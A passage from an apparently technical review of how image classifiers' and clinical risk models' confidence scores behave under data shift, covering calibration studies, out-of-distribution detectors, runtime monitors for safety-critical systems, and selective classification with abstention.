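No comparable formula exists for a change in the images, so researchers have had to measure its effects. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of confidence methods under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on distorted copies of the test images. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each, which produced 80 shifted versions of each test set with the correct labels unchanged.

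As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and confidence did not fall in step with it, so calibration got worse too. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, kept the ECE low under mild distortion, but the ECE rose considerably under stronger distortion. Temperature scaling still did much better than the plain softmax score. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy and, under strong distortion, the lowest ECE. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium and strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

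Results on familiar data can be a poor basis for choosing a method. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Ovadia and colleagues found that one approximation to the Bayesian calculation had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test images, but the best Brier score by a wide margin when they rotated or moved the digits a long way.

Some image models are now exceptions to the usual summary of this work, which for several years was that networks are overconfident and become more so when the data shift.

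### Newer models that start out underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from 2022 or 2023 and which they call current-generation. They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 97 shifted versions. Of these, 95 were made by applying 19 types of artificial distortion at five severities. The other two, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, consist of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer images collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images chosen because an older network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.

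On familiar images, the newer models were more accurate but had a higher calibration error, because their confidence was too low.

| On ordinary ImageNet images | ConvNeXt | Vision Transformer (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 81.8% |
| ECE of the raw scores | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 1.6% | 2.1% |

As artificial distortion became more severe, the older models' ECE rose, as in 2019, while the newer models' ECE fell. On the real photographs in ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ordinary ImageNet, and the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration became much worse, while the newer models' ECE hardly changed.

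Hekler and colleagues explain this by noting that shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. This makes an overconfident model more overconfident, but moves an underconfident one toward the diagonal of the reliability diagram, where it may end up slightly above or below the line.

This also explains why recalibration can do harm. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which makes its scores more extreme. That improves calibration on familiar images but removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of a shift. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the fifth. More elaborate corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels. Recalibration raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2 too, where the shift is moderate. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2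 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer, which began overconfident, generally benefited on both. Still, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, including under severe shift.

### A smaller gap with more errors

A model's ECE can fall after a shift even as its accuracy drops, so a lower ECE does not show that the model copes well with the new data. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence on familiar scans, but 75% accuracy and 74% mean confidence on new ones. If it is underconfident at every confidence level on both sets, ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, so it falls from 9 percentage points to 1.

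| | Familiar scans | New scans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 77% | 74% |
| ECE | 9 points | 1 point |
| Errors in 20,000 scans | 2,800 | 5,000 |

On the new scans, the model's error rate nearly doubled, but its calibration improved. Accuracy fell by 11 points, from 86% to 75%, while mean confidence fell by only 3. Because the model had previously been underconfident, these changes brought mean confidence closer to accuracy. If the vendor had first corrected the underconfidence by raising mean confidence to 86%, the same 3-point drop would have left the model 8 points overconfident on the new scans.

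The Brier score reflects the deterioration. If every prediction had the mean confidence, the Brier score for whether the label is right would rise from 0.129 to 0.188. Generalisation concerns how often the model is right in the new setting, while ECE measures only how well its confidence matches that rate, whatever the rate is.

A match between confidence and accuracy is still useful for some decisions. If a model is wrong about one time in four, a doctor who sees "74%" is better informed than one who sees "86%". But the hospital can't count on two errors cancelling, because whether they do depends on the size of the shift in the data.

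### Medical images

The favourable result for newer models did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin-lesion photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans. On all four tasks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, which are built from local image filters, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformer models. Temperature scaling helped about as much on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three tasks. The more flexible corrections, which had done best on ImageNet, were less reliable than temperature scaling on medical images.

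They also distorted the skin images in 15 ways, some typical of clinics, such as black corners or lettering. This time calibration error rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy, but its calibration no longer improved as the images got worse. Hekler and colleagues infer that the earlier pattern came from extensive training on similar photographs, not from the design of the networks. They didn't test this by varying the training, so the cause remains open. The skin-lesion result is probably more relevant to the eye hospital, whose vendor would also have adapted a general model to a fairly small medical collection.

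### Remedies and their price

Testers can control artificial distortions, but results on them don't always hold for natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained their 420 models on tasks with real differences between the training and test data, such as a different make of mammography scanner, tissue stained by a different laboratory, or wildlife cameras in different places. They combined five ways of training with ten ways of correcting the confidence scores after training.

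The most effective correction for a single model was to add photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with any of the tasks, to the labelled cases used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary cases worked well. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like textures. It probably works because none of the available labels is right for a texture, so these images push the fit toward lower confidence. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, and the methods did not differ significantly once they all had access to the textures.

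Changes to training also helped if the developer made no correction afterwards. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right label to slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation rewards more spread-out predictions. Together, they gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks, and halved it in two of them. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After a standard correction, none of the special training methods was reliably better than ordinary training.

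But the corrections worsened calibration on familiar data in five of the eight tasks, including the retinal one. The effect was especially large for corrections that used textures. This fits the ImageNet results. When a correction uses a single temperature, lowering confidence enough for difficult new images lowers it too much for familiar ones.

Ensembles largely avoided this trade-off. Averaging three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues used. Under shift, correcting each model before averaging worked better than correcting the average, but on familiar data it worked worse. The textures that helped single models often made ensembles worse. The best results came from ensembles of adapted foundation models, each corrected with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging. A hospital that wants a robust score could reasonably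 ask its vendor for this combination, though the study ranks methods and does not establish how large the error would be at a new site.

### Satellite images under cloud

Foundation models do not always give this protection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, some trained on satellite images and others on ordinary photographs, as a basis for classifying satellite and aerial pictures. They kept each model fixed, trained a simple classifier on top of it, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

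On clear images, the two groups were almost equal, with about 84% accuracy and an ECE of 3 to 4%. Under the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%, and all but one of the models had an ECE above 20%. At the highest level, where cloud covered the whole scene, accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 32% to 82%. Low accuracy is expected when cloud hides the scene, but confidence should also have fallen. Instead it stayed high, and almost every model became overconfident. Motion blur had a much smaller effect.

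The models trained on satellite images had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity. Lehmann and colleagues found that these models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that the simple classifier receives, changed less when cloud or noise degraded the image. This may explain the higher ECE, because the classifier had less information that the image was degraded. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and one model with very stable representations was the least overconfident of all.

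Ranking models on clear images barely helped predict which would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means about 54% of pairs of models keep their order, compared with 50% by chance. None of the 152 papers on satellite foundation models that the team examined reported a calibration measure, so few developers would have noticed.

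The usual remedies did little. For the satellite models under moderate cloud, temperature scaling fitted to clear images left the average ECE at 40%. Ensembles helped somewhat, but less than Roschewitz and colleagues found, perhaps because the members here shared one fixed model and differed only in the small classifier on top. The same trade-off was sharper when a Gaussian process, a statistical method with built-in uncertainty estimates, replaced that classifier. The ECE roughly halved under heavy cloud but tripled on clear images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

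These results come from simulated damage and from models the team did not fully retrain. Roschewitz and colleagues fully retrained theirs, which may partly explain why foundation models look so much better in their study.

### Letting the correction depend on the input

One way to avoid the trade-off is to lower confidence only on unfamiliar images. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Query2Uncertainty* for software that locates cars and pedestrians around a vehicle. Ordinary recalibration applies the same correction to every input, whereas their method estimates how common an object's internal representation was among correct detections in training and adjusts the temperature accordingly. They report better calibration than with standard corrections on both familiar and shifted data, for a camera system and a laser-based one.

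Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tried a similar idea on a small physical car driving round an indoor track. A network looks at one camera image and estimates the probability that the car will still be safely on course up to 50 frames later. The method divides the log-odds of that probability by

$$T = T_0 \, e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta},$$

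where $T_0$ is the ordinary temperature, $\rho$ measures how unusual the image looks, $\delta$ measures how unusual the car's movement and steering are, and the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ come from practice data. If an odd image raises $T$ from 1 to 2, for example, a score of 95% drops to 81%.

The team fitted the weights using some kinds of disturbance, then tested the method on four others: darkness, a blurred camera, random errors in steering and throttle, and delayed images.

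| Method | Average ECE over the four conditions |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 21.8% |
| An earlier density-based method | 18.4% |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 11.6% |

Almost all of the gain over simpler versions came from the image measure $\rho$. Mao and colleagues had expected steering faults to need the measure $\delta$, but a car with faulty steering soon drifts to places where the camera's view is unusual. $\delta$ might matter more on a system whose faults don't change the camera's view.

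An ECE of 11.6% is still large for a prediction about safety, and on normal driving it was 12.1%. The underlying network also became much worse at telling safe moments from unsafe ones. Given one of each, it scored the safe moment higher 94% of the time in normal driving but only 68% in the dark. The method can't correct those errors because changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted label.

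It is also unclear how widely the approach works. The earlier density-based method in the table was the strongest existing method on the car. But when Roschewitz and colleagues tried a density-based method on their eight tasks, it helped considerably on mammograms, made little difference on several tasks and sometimes made calibration worse.

### A sepsis score at different hospitals

Hospitals have already faced many of these problems with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100.

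Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the sepsis scores in 2021, and other hospitals later tested them too. These tests found that the scores were poorly calibrated and often ranked patients badly. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations of the first version, so the product's usefulness varied widely from place to place.

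Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had tuned it. The second version beat the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. To compare the sites, the team found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

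| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that reach that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Visits reaching that score that involve sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. Prevalence alone can't explain this, because if the sites had used an identical model and differed only in how common sepsis was, one threshold would have caught 60% of cases everywhere and flagged the same share of patients without sepsis. The sites also differed in their local tuning and their patients. At Michigan and Oregon, more of the cases began after the patient had left the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting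 that such cases are harder to predict.

Their figures may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. Doctors saw the alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and cultures, so an alert could help cause the outcome it predicted. The team found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect less likely. Because every site had tuned the model, the study provides no evidence of how it performs without tuning.

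Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hid the model's scores from doctors so that they could not react to its alerts. They trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later visits. Even after this local training, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

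They then evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. This amounts to a concept shift, because the definition of the outcome changed while the patients and the model stayed the same.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used in training) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 5% |
| SEP-1 (used for hospital quality reports) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (used for public health) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% |

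The model ranked patients best under SEP-1 but was also worst calibrated there, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed the poor calibration. The errors of 5 to 7% are each larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients, every week and found no decline over the five and a half months of the test. The weekly checks did not include calibration.

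## Whether confidence can flag unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A badly calibrated score can still be useful for sorting. If the hospital's classifier scored unfamiliar images lower than familiar ones, or its wrong labels lower than its right ones, staff could send the lowest-scoring scans to a specialist even if the scores weren't accurate probabilities. But a network can give some of its highest scores to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

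### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network can make high-confidence predictions on inputs unlike any it was trained on. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive inputs, the network's output $z$ is a linear function of its input $x$ plus a constant, $z = Vx + a$. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

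Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between the raw outputs for labels $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for label $k$. The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so the top label pulls ever further ahead and its softmax score approaches 100%. With two labels and a gap of $0.5\alpha + 1$, for example, confidence is 82% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.8% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.998% at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling only postpones this. With $T = 2$, confidence at $\alpha = 20$ is still 99.6%.

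The theorem requires that no region has two labels with identical rows in $V$, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It holds for almost every direction, and the exceptions are those in which two labels tie exactly. It does not specify how far an input must be scaled before confidence becomes high. It also does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

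The team therefore tested images within that range. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped them back to valid values. Depending on the training set, 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. A clinic's camera is unlikely to produce such images, and the effect was milder on real photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its ten labels. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced its mean confidence on the house numbers to 26% without loss of accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, mean confidence was still 76%.

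Numbers in a medical record can go further out of range than pixels, for instance if someone enters a value in the wrong unit. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, then multiplied one randomly chosen feature of the patients' data by up to 10,000. Most of the models became more confident as the value became more extreme, and ordinary ensembles and dropout sampling did not prevent this. Four methods did flag the corrupted data: two that model the records rather than the outcome, an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ, and a Bayesian network that was poor at predicting deaths.

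Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of the training data to see whether the models would be less certain about them. The models' uncertainty reliably identified only newborns as unfamiliar. It barely beat chance at identifying emergency admissions, even though the models predicted deaths less well in that group, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for patients in general.

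### How detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the softmax confidence as its score and flags inputs with low confidence.

The energy score uses the raw outputs before softmax discards their overall size:

$$S(x) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The energy score separates the two earlier cases that share a softmax score of 98%. It is about 5.9 for the image with raw outputs of 5.9 and 2.0, and about −6.1 for the image with raw outputs of −6.1 and −10.0, so a detector can treat the second image as suspicious.

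Distance-based detectors look one step earlier, at the list of numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its last layer. The developer finds the average $\mu_c$ of these lists for each label $c$ in the training data, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much they vary. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label is

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

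Because the distance divides each deviation by the usual variation in that direction, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the distance where the standard deviation is 2, but 100 where it is 0.1. A cruder variant, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' representations and rejects any input whose representation falls outside them.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also flag wrong predictions, but it misses any error that the members share. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), consistency checks can show that two models share errors but not which of the claims they agree on are wrong. A detector that used only the better model's internal activations found shared errors slightly better than one that used both models' activations. In the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, disagreement among dropout samples performed no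 better under distribution shift than the measure of noise, although in theory it should have.

### AUROC and false alarms

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which the sepsis studies call AUC. Here it is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Hein and colleagues' results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with softmax confidence as the detector, show how much a reader can miss by looking only at the AUROC.

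| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence | AUROC | Share flagged if 5% of ordinary images are flagged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 0.850 | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 0.856 | 28.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 0.827 | 18.2% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.85, but it misses nearly four in five pictures of house numbers at a threshold that a busy clinic might accept.

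AUROC also does not account for how rare the bad cases are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 yearly scans is unfamiliar, and a far better detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scans but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If its scores for unfamiliar and ordinary scans followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.99.

| | Scans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 19 |
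| Ordinary | 19,980 | 999 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,018 |

Only 19 of the 1,018 alarms (about 2%) are real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

A detector with so many false alarms may still be worth using. At the earlier costs of 0.5 units for a specialist's reading and 40 for a missed disease, the alarms cost 509 units a year. The detector would save more than that if at least 13 of the 19 unfamiliar scans showed disease that the classifier would otherwise have missed. The same false-alarm rate would be intolerable in a car that brakes at every alarm.

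### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The hospital in the example wants to catch unfamiliar scans, but it is wrong labels that harm patients. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that runtime monitors should try to detect the model's errors directly. They call the inputs that a model gets right its scope, and an input that it gets wrong "out of model scope".

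A model can be wrong on a familiar input and right on an unfamiliar one. One network labelled 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% of the same images at twice the brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define than wrong predictions, because there is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes unfamiliar.

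Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images to measure how well it would catch a network's errors. The detector rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted everything else. They tested it with two networks on 27 combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar images, covering new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors). Even with new kinds of object, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed more on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

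Those test sets contain many unfamiliar images, which makes the detector look better than it would at the hospital. If 20 of the hospital's 20,000 scans a year are unfamiliar and the classifier mislabels all of them, along with 2% of the rest, it makes about 420 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would catch 20 of those errors, fewer than 5%.

The choice of target also changes which monitor looks best. When the team compared six real monitors, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors, but this did not show up in a test on unfamiliar images. Developers normally fit a monitor to all of the training data, including examples the network gets wrong. The team found that leaving those examples out, which is easy to do, raised the share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

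### Simple confidence against newer scores

Plain softmax confidence is hard to beat for catching errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another. They measured the error rate among the images a system accepts, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds. A more accurate classifier lowers this average, and so does a better ranking of its errors. None of the newer methods beat the softmax baseline (in some cases averaged over dropout samples) across a realistic range of failures.

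The newer scores did better than softmax confidence mainly when the images came from a very different source and contained entirely new kinds of object. When a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on TinyImageNet, a collection of other photographs, the average error rate was 22.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 25.5% for softmax confidence. On wildlife photographs with a subtler shift, it was 17.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 7.1% for softmax confidence. A hospital that changes its cameras faces a shift closer to the subtler one.

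Rounding may have made softmax confidence look worse than it is in some earlier comparisons. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round very high confidence scores to exactly 100%, which erases the order among them. For one transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected about 82% of the scores, and the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, and simple probability-based scores were again the best at catching errors on familiar images. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training images. In convolutional networks, scores based on raw outputs did well when the difference was small, and scores based on the geometry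 of the network's internal features became more competitive as it grew.

This is a problem for a developer, who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly address it by predicting which scores will work well for a network, using only measurements of how tightly its internal representations cluster by label. They learned the pattern from one convolutional design and applied it to another, which gave a shortlist of about eight scores per network. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the best single score applied everywhere. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. The developer also still has to choose one score from the shortlist.

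### Whether a classifier can recognise what it never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns only the features that separate its labels from one another, because its training does not reward it for learning what separates all of them from everything else.

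Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require telling cats from dogs, so the network's representations of the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To test how much information larger models' representations contain, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data. This result establishes a limit only for linear methods, although Li and colleagues apply it to any method that uses those representations. Real detectors did even worse than the linear classifier.

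They object to confidence scores because uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether any label fits. An ordinary photograph that shows several objects gets low confidence because several labels fit, while a striped texture can get high confidence even though none do. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, methods based on the network's outputs accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average across 14 models.

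The usual remedies have problems of their own:

- **More data for ensembles and Bayesian methods.** Disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even for inputs that remain unfamiliar. In a small Bayesian experiment, detection got worse as Li and colleagues added training data.
- **An extra label for "anything else".** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
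- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

The loss of accuracy on altered images points to a more general conflict between generalising to changed inputs and detecting them. A hospital wants a classifier whose answers stay the same when the camera changes, but the closer the developer gets to this, the less the classifier's outputs can reveal the change. Li and colleagues conclude that for mild shifts, good generalisation is often a better aim than detection.

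Part of their critique is weaker if the goal is to detect wrong predictions. Low confidence on a photograph with several objects is a mistake for a detector of unfamiliar images, but it is reasonable for an error monitor because the predicted label is more likely to be wrong. Confidently labelling the dog a "cat" is a failure for both. Ranking scans by confidence can therefore catch many of the errors caused by ambiguity, but it offers little protection against a disease that was never among the developer's labels.

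The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds only limited work on verifying detectors of unfamiliar inputs in safety-critical settings. It also notes that the detectors' measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the tester chooses.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but it doesn't show that developers can find it before the system goes into use. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers could choose one. They paired each of 24 monitors with each of nine threats, such as blurred images, new kinds of object and adversarial attacks. For each pair, they set the threshold using four different collections of images, then measured how well the monitor separated errors from correct answers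 on ordinary images mixed with the threat.

The best thresholds came from tuning on ordinary images together with examples of the actual threat. But a monitor is least needed when a developer has such examples, since they could be used to train the classifier. Adding the eight other threats to prepare the monitor for any threat did not help, because the images' scores varied so widely that the threshold suited none of them well. Including the actual threat alongside the others made no significant difference, because they diluted its effect.

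The rule for picking the threshold mattered too. A common choice is to maximise F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If 80% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.89, and in 116 of 864 early runs the rule did produce a monitor that rejected everything. Dang and colleagues fixed this either by balancing the tuning data or by maximising

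$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of errors rejected} \times \text{share of correct answers accepted}},$$

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. For a developer who doesn't know the threat, they recommend tuning on ordinary images alone and maximising the g-mean. A monitor tuned this way still does worse than one tuned to the right threat, so published results that assume a well-chosen threshold probably overstate what a monitor would achieve in use. Some abstention methods do come with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee rests on assumptions about the data the system will meet.

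### Monitors for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second checks whether four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, fall within the range of the training images. The third looks for errors by comparing the network's raw outputs with the ranges found for correct detections. None of the three simply applies a threshold to the confidence score.

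The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them under a strict standard, which required its outline of the runway to closely match the true one. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
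| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Raw outputs | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors' combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains, so each caught mostly different errors. The images that passed all three monitors were still wrong 17.7% of the time. The monitor designed to detect errors was the most selective, since 38% of the images it rejected were wrong, compared with 22% or less for each of the others.

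The monitors' ranking changed when the team corrupted the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor of image properties caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, while the monitor of raw outputs caught only 6%. Under medium fog, the network was still right on 74% of images, but the monitor of image properties rejected 79% of all images. Under a medium level of one type of blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor of image properties caught only about one in six of those errors.

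Dario and colleagues deliberately tested simple monitors on a small network, and more sophisticated ones would presumably do better. Their count of false alarms is also a little unfair to the check of operating conditions, because an aircraft outside its design domain should not rely on the network even when the network is right. They also judged each image separately, whereas a landing aircraft receives a continuous stream of images and could do without some of them. Even so, they conclude that monitors like these reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems, where a monitor would in any case be only one part of the assurance case.

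## Abstaining when confidence is low and offering sets of answers

The landing monitors had no limit set in advance on how many errors they would let through. A developer can set such a limit with enough labelled cases from the setting where the system will be used, and this ability is the strongest technical argument for confidence scores. The method works with any network, and the scores don't have to be true probabilities. However, new cases must come from the same source as the labelled ones.

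### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A classifier abstains when its confidence $\kappa(x)$ in a case $x$ falls below a threshold $\theta$, and the case then goes to a person. Coverage, $\phi$, is the share of cases that the classifier keeps. Selective risk, $R$, is its error rate on those cases:

$$\phi(\theta) = \Pr[\kappa(x) \ge \theta], \qquad R(\theta) = \Pr[f(x) \ne y \mid \kappa(x) \ge \theta].$$

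In the earlier test on 1,000 scans, the classifier was right on 564 of the 600 scans with 95% confidence and on 240 of the 400 with 70% confidence. If the hospital accepts every label, coverage is 100% and 19.6% of the labels are wrong. If it accepts only the labels with 95% confidence, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to 6%. Most classifiers produce many scores, so there are many possible thresholds. Plotting the error rate against coverage for each threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The average error rate that Jaeger and colleagues used to compare scores is the area under this curve.

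The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier had given 60% and 51% instead of 95% and 70%, the same 600 scans would still come first and the curve would not change. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use this to defend the softmax score against the complaint that it isn't a real probability. They compared it with a score based on dropout sampling. The two curves were nearly identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but softmax did better on ImageNet, where its error rate at 60% coverage was 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout.

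Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw that the area under the curve doesn't measure calibration, because users can't easily interpret a score that only ranks. This matters if the hospital sets its threshold with the expected-cost rule, which needs calibrated probabilities. If it sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled scans, a good ranking is enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to count errors where costs are hard to state, and their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

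### A threshold with a guarantee

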